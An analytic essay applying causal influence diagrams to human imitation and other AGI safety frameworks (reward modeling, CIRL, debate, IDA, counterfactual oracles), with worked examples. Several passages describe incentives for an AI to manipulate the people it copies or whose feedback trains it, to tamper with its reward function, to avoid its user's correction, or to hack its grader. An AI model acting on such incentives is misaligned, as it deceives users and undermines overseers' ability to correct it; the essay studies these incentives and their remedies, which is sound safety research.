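# Human Imitation in the Causal Influence Diagrams of AGI Safety Frameworks

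## What the 2019 paper models and where imitation falls in it

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem that shows what an agent controls, what it can see when it chooses, and what it is trying to achieve. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), by Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, uses CIDs to compare proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can exceed human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks. The paper contains no diagram of imitation, in which a system learns to produce the action that a human demonstrator would produce in the same situation, and the word "imitation" does not appear in it. Its only connection to imitation is a sentence in Section 3.1, which says that "act-based agents" have the same causal structure as supervised learning,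 the standard method of training a system on examples with known answers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described act-based agents in 2015 and counted imitation learners among them.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Take a person who decides in the morning whether to carry an umbrella. The morning's air pressure influences both the forecast and the afternoon's rain. The person reads the forecast and chooses, and the comfort of the day then depends on the rain and the umbrella. As a CID:

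- pressure → forecast ⇢ umbrella → comfort
- pressure → rain → comfort

Pressure, forecast and rain are chance nodes. Each takes its value with a probability that depends on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Umbrella is a decision node, which Everitt and colleagues draw as a square. Comfort is a utility node, drawn as a diamond, and the agent tries to make its value as large as possible. Solid arrows stand for causal influence. The dotted arrow into the decision is an information link, which shows what the agent can see when it decides. Of the variables in the graph, this person can base the choice only on the forecast.

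A policy is a rule that gives a choice for every possible forecast, and we can find the best one by comparing average comfort. Suppose comfort is 10 on a dry day without the umbrella, 8 on a dry day with it, 6 on a wet day with it and 0 on a wet day without it. If rain follows a wet forecast 70% of the time, carrying the umbrella gives an average comfort of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6, and leaving it at home gives 3. If rain follows a dry forecast 10% of the time, carrying it gives 7.8 and leaving it gives 9. So the best policy is to carry the umbrella only when the forecast is wet. The 2019 paper has no worked numbers like these, and its reasoning is based only on the arrows.

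The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. There is no arrow from umbrella to rain, because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. There is no information link from rain to umbrella, because the person chooses in the morning and cannot yet see the afternoon's weather. There is also no arrow from forecast to rain, even though the two usually go together. If someone swapped the forecast, the person would choose differently and might get wet, but the same rain would fall.

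Under Everitt and colleagues' general test, an accurate diagram has a directed path from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention on X could affect Y. A missing path is therefore a factual claim that intervening on X could not affect Y. Anyone who leaves out a real influence will draw wrong conclusions about what the agent has reason to do.

The graph must also account for correlations between variables. In the example, the pressure node has to stay because without it nothing would explain why forecast and rain agree. Within those limits, the modeller has some freedom to merge variables, split them or leave them out, and could represent the weather with one node or ten. The paper describes this as a trade-off between detail and the big picture.

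### Frameworks and the two groups

The paper compares "frameworks", by which Everitt and colleagues mean ways of building or training an AI system, or of placing it in an environment, so that it learns or achieves some goal. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward, is a framework, and Q-learning is one algorithm that implements it. A safety framework is one designed to highlight or fix a problem in AGI safety.

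The 2019 paper acknowledges that a system's real behaviour depends on the training algorithm and on how the designers specify the task. It leaves both out because such details can hide patterns common to every intelligent system within a framework, and it aims to predict those patterns as systems become more capable. The paper also uses a common notation so that safety frameworks can be compared. Researchers had proposed them in different vocabularies, which made it hard to tell how two schemes for learning a user's preferences differed. The drawback of leaving out the training details is that the analysis treats a trained system as if it were still pursuing its training reward.

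Seven of the paper's thirteen diagrams build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. At each step of an MDP, the agent acts, and its action and the environment's current state together determine the probabilities of the next state, which brings a reward. The other six diagrams show question-answering systems.

| Group | Design | In brief |
|---|---|---|
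| MDP-based | Standard reinforcement learning (three versions) | The agent seeks reward in a known, an unknown or a partly hidden environment |
| MDP-based | Reinforcement learning with a modifiable reward function | The agent can alter the mechanism that computes its reward |
| MDP-based | Current-RF optimization | The agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now |
| MDP-based | Reward modeling | The agent learns what to value from human feedback |
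| MDP-based | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | Human and agent pursue one reward that only the human knows |
| Question-answering | Supervised learning | The correct answer does not depend on the system's answer |
| Question-answering | Supervised learning with self-fulfilling prophecies | The answer can change the outcome that decides whether it was right |
| Question-answering | Counterfactual oracle | The system's reward comes from a world in which nobody reads its answer |
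| Question-answering | Debate | Two systems argue, and the one that convinces the user gets the reward |
| Question-answering | Supervised iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) | A user combines weak systems' answers to easy questions into training answers for a stronger system |
| Question-answering | Comprehensive AI services | Many limited services pass their outputs to one another |

The paper appeared in August 2019 at an AI safety workshop in Macao, held alongside the AI conference IJCAI. The dblp bibliography's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists it under "Reinforcement Learning Safety", although almost half of its diagrams concern question-answering. Causal Incentives, the research group in which Everitt continued this work, lists only the workshop paper and not DeepMind's preprint, but this does not prove that the two texts match word for word.

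### Human behaviour in the MDP group

Two parts of the MDP group might look like imitation, because in both the agent learns from what people do.

For reward modeling, Everitt and colleagues list demonstrations among the kinds of feedback a human can give, along with preferences, numerical rewards and sketches of the reward. But the demonstrations train a model of the reward, and the agent then looks for actions that score well under that model. Suppose a person demonstrates making tea. An imitator succeeds by doing what the person did, while a reward-modeling agent succeeds by reaching states that its model scores highly. If the model gives a high score to a full cup, the agent can fill the cup in any way that works, including one that no human would use.

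The other place is CIRL, where the human acts in the same environment as the agent, and the agent observes the human's actions as evidence about their shared reward. An agent that sees someone reach for the teapot gains nothing from reaching for it too, and would probably do better to boil the water. Copying may be useful in either framework, but neither rewards it for its own sake.

### The sentence on act-based agents

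Imitation falls in the question-answering group through a citation. After describing supervised learning and noting that some people call the setup "Tool AI", Everitt and colleagues write, "So called Act-based agents share the same causal structure", and cite Christiano's 2015 post. They don't argue for the claim or say which act-based agents they mean.

The post fills in the second step. On the website Arbital, which carries a copy of it with readers' comments, Christiano gives the name to three kinds of learning system:

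- Approval-directed agents take the action that the user would most approve of.
- Imitation learners take the action that the user would tell them to take.
- Narrow value learners take the action that the user would prefer them to take.

If act-based agents share the structure of supervised learning, and imitation learners are act-based agents, then imitation learners share that structure too. This inference is sound, but the 2019 paper does not make it.

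Of the three kinds, imitation fits the claim most easily. In supervised learning the correct label does not depend on the system's answer, and a demonstrator's recorded action is such a label. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, went further and argued that much of supervised learning already is imitation: object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, and translation systems copy translators. Approval fits less well. If a user looks at a proposed action and then rates it, the rating depends on the agent's choice, unlike a label that existed beforehand. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss this difference.

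Even imitation fits the grouping imperfectly. The 2019 paper says that question-answering systems have safety advantages because they do not directly affect the world and do not plan far ahead. The "Tool AI" label suggests the same, and Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) describes such tools as confined to informational tasks, with humans approving and carrying out every action. An imitator that drives a car is hardly a tool in that sense, but its training reward can come about in the same way as an image classifier's, and the 2019 sentence is only about causal structure.

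### Christiano's case for act-based agents

Christiano's post is mainly about whether such agents would be safe. In his account, all three kinds serve the user's short-term preferences about actions and do not pursue some distant goal on the user's behalf. He calls these preferences "narrow" but admits that he cannot define the word exactly. His example is a machine choosing a chess move. A person can have preferences about the move itself, keeping a bishop, winning the game, the respect a win would bring to a research team, and living a fulfilling life. Somewhere in that series the preferences stop being narrow, but he does not know where, or which change is the important one.

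He also describes imitation inconsistently. In his list, imitation learners do what the user would *tell* them to do, but his safety argument relies on what users would do themselves. These can differ, since people tell machines to lift loads that they would never lift themselves. Imitation usually means copying what the demonstrator would do, which fits the safety argument better than the list.

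That argument is about robustness to error. A system needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that killing the user is something the user would not approve of, would not do and does not want. A catastrophe therefore requires the system's picture of human wishes, or the underlying framework, to be badly wrong. If the picture is only somewhat wrong, it still leads to behaviour such as "ask the user what to do, and don't manipulate them", which gives people the chance to correct the remaining errors. Christiano pictures the right behaviour as lying inside a wide crater of good-enough behaviours, and designers only have to reach one of these because they all lead to the same place in the end.

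Christiano concedes that the same property has a drawback, which is that act-based agents "only have as much foresight as the user". For the agent to act wisely, the user has to be wise and roughly the system's intellectual peer. He thinks this is less demanding than it sounds, because users can call on other technology, including other act-based agents, and can delegate to people they trust. Users also need only be close enough in ability that a human can evaluate in a few days a decision the AI makes in seconds. He proposes the scheme as a temporary one, to last at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable. The limit is tighter for a pure imitator than for other act-based agents, because people can often recognise and approve a good plan that they could not have thought of.

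Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, doubted the robustness claim, as Christiano reports in the comments on Arbital. He argued that a system that predicts humans might summarise what it has seen as "the human takes the action that maximizes expected utility", but with values or a decision theory slightly different from the human ones. In some new situation, the best action by those standards might kill the users, and the system would take it.

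"I'm not impressed by this objection," Christiano answers. He thinks such a prediction would be objectively bad and would look comically bad to a human. He asks how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain, and whether this seems obvious to people only because they are humans predicting humans. He adds that these points don't fully capture his position, and he remains confident that a system can easily predict that people won't generally endorse actions that leave them dead.

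In another comment on the same page, Ryan Carey, who later worked with Everitt on incentives in causal influence diagrams, accepts the crater picture for a system that draws its actions from the range of things humans do, but not for one that searches for the highest-scoring action, since searching hard tends to turn up strange extremes that the designers never considered. This favours imitation over approval, because an agent looking for the action with the most approval is doing that kind of search, while an imitator that samples from its prediction of the demonstrator is not.

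Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, address a variant of Yudkowsky's objection that they credit to Krueger (2019). It holds that "do X optimally" is a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the simpler one and seize control of humanity to make sure of X. They reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts but like perfect optimisers in a few special ones is more complex than one in which they always act like people. Also, no human has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so even the most careful human work in the data doesn't resemble that kind of optimal planning.

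This answer is stronger than Christiano's because it explains why the bad generalisation would lose out during training, rather than only saying that it looks absurd. It depends on an advanced learner and on data that cover a wide range of human conduct. Yudkowsky's worry was about new situations, where there is the least data. A system that recognised its own uncertainty could stop and ask the user, as Christiano hoped, but a system that copies human actions accurately in familiar cases might not do so.

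## The imitation diagram and its incentives

Everitt and colleagues describe supervised learning with four variables: a question, the system's answer, a state that supplies the correct label, and a reward. By filling in those four places, we can reconstruct the imitation diagram that their paper lacks. The question becomes the situation Q in which someone has to act. The answer becomes the imitator's action A, the state becomes the demonstrator's action S in the same situation, and the reward R is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ:

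- Q ⇢ A → R
- Q → S → R

The imitator sees the situation but not the demonstrator's action. The demonstrator responds to the same situation, so the two actions can match without either causing the other. No arrow goes directly from Q to R, because whether the actions match depends only on the actions themselves. Question-answering systems in general need that arrow, since the correctness of an answer can depend on the query itself, as Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*.

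The safety claim depends on there being no arrow from A to S. If the demonstrator acted first, or never learns what the imitator answered, the imitator cannot change the action it has to match. Everitt and colleagues note that a supervised learning system, once deployed, keeps acting as if its answer did not affect the label, "whether or not it does". The missing arrow therefore describes only training, and a deployed imitator may influence people a great deal without having learned to benefit from it.

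### Three tests for incentives

Suppose a support worker either replies to each customer request or escalates it to a manager, and an imitator learns to do the same. Requests are routine 80% of the time and unusual otherwise. The worker replies to 90% of the routine ones and escalates 80% of the unusual ones. An imitator that sees the request does best by replying to every routine one and escalating every unusual one, which matches the worker with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88. An imitator that cannot see the request does best by always replying, which matches the worker with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The difference of 0.12 is the value of information of the request Q, which is how much seeing Q before deciding raises the best achievable utility.

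The arrows alone often show whether such an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves graphical criteria for several incentives in diagrams with a single decision. If a graph fails the criterion for an incentive, no choice of probabilities can produce that incentive; if it passes, at least one choice does, but others may not. For example, if the worker replied to every request, the graph would be the same but seeing Q would have no value.

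The test for value of information applies to variables that the decision cannot affect. Such a variable has value of information if an open path connects it to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. A known variable closes any path that runs through it, except where two arrows meet head to head. In that case, the path is open only if the variable where they meet, or something downstream of it, is known. In the imitation diagram, the path Q → S → R is open because the imitator does not know S, so Q has value of information. The path S → R is also open, so S has value of information too, since an imitator that observed the worker's action would match it every time.

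A variable's value of control is how much the best achievable utility would rise if the agent could also decide how that variable behaves. The test is whether a directed path runs from the variable to a utility node after we delete the information links that carry nothing useful. S meets this condition, and the gain is again 0.12, because an imitator that could make the worker always reply would score 1.00. Q also meets it, and making every request routine would raise the best match rate from 0.88 to 0.90.

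Neither test depends on whether the agent can control the variable. An instrumental control incentive does, and its criterion is a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. The only directed path out of A is A → R, which passes through neither Q nor S. The imitator would therefore gain from controlling the worker but cannot do so through its answer.

### The most common action or the human's frequencies

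A reward for matching favours the demonstrator's most common action in each situation, so the best imitator in this example is more consistent than the worker. It never escalates a routine request, although the worker escalates one in ten. Copying the worker's frequencies would lower its score to 0.792, because it would match on only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of routine requests and 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of unusual ones.

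Under log loss, the imitator instead states a probability for each action, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. Developers use this loss to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Its negative is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting its true beliefs. For routine requests, stating a 90% chance of "reply" gives an average penalty of 0.325, while stating 99% gives 0.470. An imitator that learns these probabilities and draws its actions from them will reproduce the worker's habits, including occasional escalations. Both rewards have the same diagram, so we cannot tell from the arrows which kind of imitator we will get.

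### When the demonstrator sees the answer first

If the company shows the imitator's proposal to the worker and records what the worker then does, the diagram gains the arrow A → S. Everitt and colleagues make the same change to the supervised learning diagram, using the example of a system that predicts share prices. If traders trust the system enough, its prediction that a company's stock will be worthless in a week can bankrupt that company, and so earn the system full reward.

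Suppose the worker always follows a proposal to reply, but follows a proposal to escalate only half the time and otherwise acts as before. For an unusual request, proposing "escalate" then matches the worker's action with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while proposing "reply" matches it with probability 1.00. The imitator's best policy is therefore to propose "reply" every time, which reduces the share of requests the worker escalates from 24% without proposals to zero.

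The path A → S → R now exists, so the graph permits an instrumental control incentive on S, and with these numbers there is one. *Agent Incentives* defines this incentive by comparing the utility of the best decision with what it would be if S alone responded as though the agent had decided differently. For an unusual request, the best proposal is "reply", with utility 1.00. If the worker reacted as though the proposal had been "escalate", while the imitator's answer stayed at "reply", the two would match only 10% of the time, so the imitator's high score depends on how its answer influences the worker.

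Log loss would not prevent this. A system that predicts "reply" with certainty, and is right because the worker obeys, incurs no penalty. Its prediction is a fixed point, Oesterheld and colleagues' term for a prediction that is accurate once people have reacted to it. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. Log loss is lower when the outcome is closer to certain, so 10% and 90% both score better than 60%, whatever the depositors would prefer.

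The best-scoring prediction is often inaccurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one prediction is accurate but another scores higher. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring prediction was an average distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it brought about. A suitable scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small when there are two outcomes, but not when there are three or more, and real imitators usually have far more than two actions to choose from.

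### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

One repair takes the reward only from cases in which the answer had no chance to influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system with this kind of reward a counterfactual oracle. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe it as a biased coin toss between two modes:

- In read mode, people see the answer and the system's reward is 0 whatever happens. This cuts the arrows into R.
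- In reward mode, nobody sees the answer, and a machine later compares it with the outcome. This cuts the arrow from A to S.

No path runs from A through S to R in either mode. The frameworks paper represents the same idea as a twin network, which contains the actual world and a copy in which nobody reads the answer. It places the reward in the copy.

Suppose the system's reward is its score when nobody reads the answer, and 0 otherwise. The answer then affects the reward only when it goes unread, and in those cases the outcome does not depend on it. With a proper scoring rule, the best answer is therefore the honest expectation of what happens when nobody reads it. Suppose, for example, that the company hides the proposal from the support worker on a random 5% of requests. On a hidden unusual request, "escalate" matches the worker's action 80% of the time and "reply" 20%, so the imitator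 goes back to proposing what the worker would most often do unaided.

Answers of this kind predict what would happen if nobody read them, which is a drawback for most forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a forecast of 6 that would have been correct if unread led to a profit of 7.8 when read. The network's error fell to zero on the unread cases but not on the others. An imitator doesn't have this problem, because it should learn exactly what the human would do without help.

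The worker still has to handle the hidden requests without help, and only those requests, about 50 out of every 1,000, yield training data. They must also be handled without influence from other machines. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had shaped. A worker who turns to another assistant whenever the proposal is missing creates the same problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids hiding real answers by making the erasures only in the model world that the system uses for planning, so the result depends on how well that model captures unaided behaviour.

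Limiting the imitator to a short list of permitted answers does not solve the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle that can choose only among outputs its designers consider safe, and an imitator with two possible answers already resembles one. But they recommend this oracle for questions whose best answer stays the same when someone reads the oracle's output. Here, reading the imitator's output changes the best answer for unusual requests from "escalate" to "reply".

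Other repairs keep the answer visible but change the question. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study forecasts conditional on whatever carries the forecast's influence. An imitator could separately predict what the worker does after seeing "reply", "escalate" or nothing. If the forecast reaches the worker only through the displayed proposal, each of these questions has a stable right answer. Ordinary scoring still fails because only the forecast for the displayed proposal is tested, so the system gains if the display shows the proposal with the most predictable response. Boeken and colleagues propose either aligning the forecaster's score with the user's own utility or scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the behaviour it produces. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024)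 instead uses a zero-sum competition between several predictors.

For imitation, hiding a random share of answers seems the most natural choice, and Christiano had already proposed it under the name "counterfactual oversight". Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that Christiano's scheme is a counterfactual oracle applied to human imitation. The human labels a random subset of cases, chosen only after the learner has acted. As long as the learner cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it has no basis for behaving differently in them.

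Alex Turner objected in the comments on Wei Dai's post that this assumes too much, because the physical machine that computes the loss is not causally independent of the system it grades. Making the machine hard to hack, Turner argued, still leaves "a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Wei Dai answered that storing the output in a protected buffer and applying a simple distance measure should greatly reduce the risk. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not optimise for hacking the grader, and that the remaining worry is which goals a trained system ends up with. A reader raised the objection about the grading machine against the 2019 frameworks paper, and Everitt's group agreed that the argument is valid only under these assumptions. In the diagram, Turner's objection adds another path from A to R, through the grader, which cutting A → S does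 not remove.

### Imitation over many steps

An imitator that acts repeatedly can change the situations it will face later, so the small gain from controlling Q can add up. Suppose that replying to an unusual request makes the next *k* requests routine, perhaps because the customer gives up, while escalating it makes the next *k* unusual. Replying gives an expected total of 0.2 + 0.9*k* matches, and escalating gives 0.8 + 0.8*k*, so replying is better once *k* reaches 7. An imitator that maximised its total matches would then reply, which the worker rarely does, to reach situations where the worker is easier to copy.

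The single-decision criteria apply here if we treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, as *Agent Incentives* suggests for Markov decision processes. A path then runs from the policy through later situations to later rewards. The theory is less complete for several separate decisions. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey presents his results on which observations can matter as a step towards a full criterion. In practice, the incentive depends on whether the training method credits an early action with the rewards that follow it.

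Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, fits the imitator to recorded pairs of situations and actions. The demonstrator's actions produced every later situation in the record, so during training no arrow runs from the imitator's first action to the second situation. That arrow appears after deployment, when the imitator's mistakes lead it into situations that the record does not cover, where it makes further mistakes.

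Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed DAgger to deal with those mistakes, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). In the procedure, as described in *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), a mixture of the expert's and learner's policies gathers experience, the expert labels the situations that come up, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

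In DAgger, the learner's actions influence which situations enter the data. But each round of fitting treats those situations as fixed and measures only how closely the learner's action in each one matches the expert's, so the learner gains nothing by steering towards easy situations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes DAgger as a reduction of imitation to supervised learning with interaction. The incentives fit that description, provided the expert labels each situation without seeing the learner's choice. If the expert saw the choice first, the arrow from A to S would return.

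Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, does pass later reward back to earlier actions. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the imitator's situations and actions from the demonstrator's, and the imitator uses reinforcement learning to make them hard to tell apart over a whole run. The imitator therefore has an instrumental control incentive on later situations. This incentive differs from the one in the support example, because the discriminator could easily tell an imitator that arranged to see only routine requests from a demonstrator who also met unusual ones. GAIL rewards the imitator for steering towards the situations the demonstrator encountered. That can help it recover from mistakes, but it also means that the imitator plans ahead, which a cloned policy has no training incentive to do.

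### From AI output back to human data

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator's habits are fixed. If people act on an imitator's output, and the next imitator trains on what they did, the arrow from A to S returns between one generation and the next. For example, imitators might train with log loss, sample proposals from the probabilities they have learned, and show those proposals to the support worker. Suppose the first generation proposes escalating 80% of unusual requests. If the worker follows every "reply" but only escalates 90% of the time after "escalate", the worker escalates 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of unusual cases in the new record. The second generation learns that rate, and the rate in the next record is 65%. After ten rounds it is 28%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

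No imitator in this sequence gains by steering, because each one only learns to reproduce a finished record. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated training which holds the outcome fixed in each round leads, under suitable conditions, to a fixed point. Where there are several, which one it reaches depends on things like the starting point, not on which would score best. With log loss, the only fixed point for unusual requests in this example is never to escalate. Escalation declines because the worker follows "reply" more readily than "escalate". With a match reward, the imitators would propose "escalate" for every unusual request, the worker would escalate 90% of them, and the process would stop there. The speed and direction of a real loop would depend on how people respond to suggestions. Language models could be part of such a loop whenever people write with their help and later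 models train on the text.

Selection between generations can bring the incentive back. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Christiano says that most training algorithms in use roughly optimise reward within an episode, which is one run through a task during training. Another commenter contrasts this with population-based training, which keeps the copies that perform best and so can reward effects that carry over between episodes. A company could unintentionally do something similar if it compared versions of the imitator by how often workers ended up agreeing with them. A version that proposed the worker's usual unaided action would score 0.98 and one that always proposed "reply" would score 1.00, so the company would keep the version that steers workers, even if both had trained only on recorded behaviour. Comparing them on a random sample of requests that workers handled without seeing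 a proposal would reverse the ranking, with the first version scoring 0.88 and the second 0.76.

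## How imitation compares with the other frameworks

An imitator trained on recorded actions gains nothing by influencing the person it copies, because no path runs from its answer through that person to its reward. We look for such paths in the other frameworks that Everitt and colleagues diagrammed. For the MDP-based diagrams, we again treat the choice of a whole policy, Π, as one decision. Where a human or a second system also makes decisions, we hold that player's policy fixed. Everitt and colleagues take neither step and name only a few incentives, so we work out the rest from their equations.

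### Reinforcement learning

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the state of the world, which the agent's actions change:

- Π → S → R

The agent can therefore gain by influencing the world. This makes the method useful, since we can reward a delivery robot when the parcel has arrived. But the agent can also gain by influencing anything that helps bring about a rewarded state, including people.

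A real reward function runs on a computer that is itself part of the world. If the agent can change the function's parameters Θᴿ, there is a second path:

- Π → Θᴿ → R

Here the frameworks paper does name the incentive. The agent can get more reward by changing the reward function instead of improving the state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small grid game. The intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change what the function rewards. It gets the most reward by making the function reward both rocks and diamonds and then collecting both.

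Current-reward-function optimization removes the path through Θᴿ, because later changes to the reward function no longer affect how the agent scores its plans. In the grid game, an agent that plans as if its present reward function will control all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds. But an agent that foresees its own correction expects its later self to stop collecting rocks, so it stays away from the user. Merging all the actions into one policy hides this second case, because it assumes a single objective governs them all.

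### Reward modeling

For reward modeling, the frameworks paper gives two equations:

- D_i = G(S₁, A₁, …, S_i, A_i; Θᴴ)
- R_i = M(S_i | D₁, …, D_{i−1})

The feedback D_i at step i comes from a process G, which takes in everything the agent has done so far and the human's hidden preferences Θᴴ. The reward R_i is the score that the model M gives to the current state after training on all earlier feedback. Two paths therefore lead from the policy to the reward:

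- Π → S → R
- Π → D → R

The paper doesn't discuss the second path, but that path permits an incentive to influence the feedback. Suppose a support agent handles 21 requests, and a manager gives feedback on the first. For each request, the agent can try to fix the problem, which succeeds 70% of the time and scores 1 when it does, or close the ticket without fixing anything, which scores 0. Trying to fix every problem gives an expected total of 14.7. But if the agent persuades the first customer not to complain, the manager praises the closed ticket, and the model learns to give every closed ticket a score of 1. The agent then scores 20 points by closing the remaining 20 tickets without fixing anything.

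If the only feedback is a set of demonstrations recorded in advance, the path through D closes, but the agent can still search for states that the model scores too highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. Continuing to collect feedback during training lets the user spot and correct such exploits, but it also reopens the path from the agent's behaviour to the feedback. An imitator with a fixed record of actions doesn't face this trade-off, though it can't benefit from the corrections.

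For simplicity, Everitt and colleagues did not give the reward model its own node in the diagram. The diagram therefore omits other targets that Leike and colleagues list, such as the code that implements the model and the machine register that holds the reward.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The frameworks paper distinguishes CIRL from reward modeling by the arrows in their diagrams, though the two look similar if we read the human's actions in CIRL as feedback. In CIRL, the agent observes the human's actions, which change the next state, and the human's preferences directly affect the reward. In reward modeling, the preferences affect the reward only through the feedback. A CIRL agent also never sees its rewards, so it may still be unsure at the end how well it did.

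With the human's policy held fixed, the main paths in CIRL are:

- Π → S → R
- Π → S → Aᴴ → S′ → R′
- Θᴴ → R

Aᴴ is the human's action, and S′ and R′ are the later state and reward. Deceiving the manager in the support example would not benefit the agent here, because misleading evidence doesn't change what the manager really wants. It would only leave the agent with a worse idea of how to earn its reward.

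Everitt, Hutter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents that learn the human's preferences directly, a class in which they include CIRL. Under their assumptions, such an agent can gain from influencing the human's data only by making them more informative. Even this could be harmful, and they give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. They also assume that the data do not themselves affect the world, but in the frameworks paper's CIRL diagram the human's actions do, so the agent has another reason to influence them. It might put the teapot within reach so that the human makes tea, which is helpful if the human wants tea. An agent that wrongly believes the human wants tea might hide the coffee.

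*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why a robot should not simply copy people's goals. A robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, without wanting coffee itself. The paper treats apprenticeship learning, in which a robot watches demonstrations and then acts alone, as a special case of CIRL. In one example, a human who alone knows how much paperclips and staples are worth can make two items in total, while the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

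Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 and a staple 0.48. A human expert working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, and a robot that literally imitated the expert would do the same. If the robot instead tries to infer the values, starts out treating every split as equally likely, and assumes the human is doing the best work possible, it will estimate a paperclip's value at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are really worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, the robot can infer that the human values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by teaching than by giving an expert demonstration.

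CIRL depends on how the agent interprets the human. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that the usual assumption of roughly rational behaviour may not hold for data that the agent has corrupted. Leike and colleagues add that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying prior beliefs about that function. CIRL also assumes that people can observe their own reward function, but they are often unaware of some of their preferences.

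### The question-answering frameworks

In debate, the user is on the path by design:

- Q ⇢ A → J → R

In debate, A stands for one system's statements and J for the user's judgment, which decides who wins. Each system gains by influencing what the user thinks, and the safeguard is that its opponent gains by exposing its errors. In an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper calls an empirical question.

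Irving and colleagues compare training methods to classes of computational problems. Supervised learning from a human's answers corresponds to problems the human can solve directly, and imitation belongs in this lowest class. Reinforcement learning from the human's judgments corresponds to problems whose solutions the human can check. Debate corresponds to a class believed to be much larger, in which a short exchange can settle a question that depends on a huge tree of arguments. In their only experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debating systems chose the pixels.

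Supervised IDA is much closer to imitation. The next system trains to reproduce Â, the answer that a human has put together from the current system's replies to easier questions:

- Q ⇢ A → R
- Q → Â → R

Amplification fits the imitation diagram, with an assisted human as the demonstrator. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the training step supervised learning, but the system learns to predict the output of a human working with copies of it. Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate the human's own part, which is choosing the subquestions and combining the replies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explicitly defines "imitative amplification" as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

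Within one training round, the system cannot gain by influencing Â. Its replies shape the answers used in later rounds, but ordinary supervised training doesn't optimize them for that effect. Christiano and colleagues hope that the final system will approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the human. They tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The method needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments don't show whether people can break up messy real problems in the same way.

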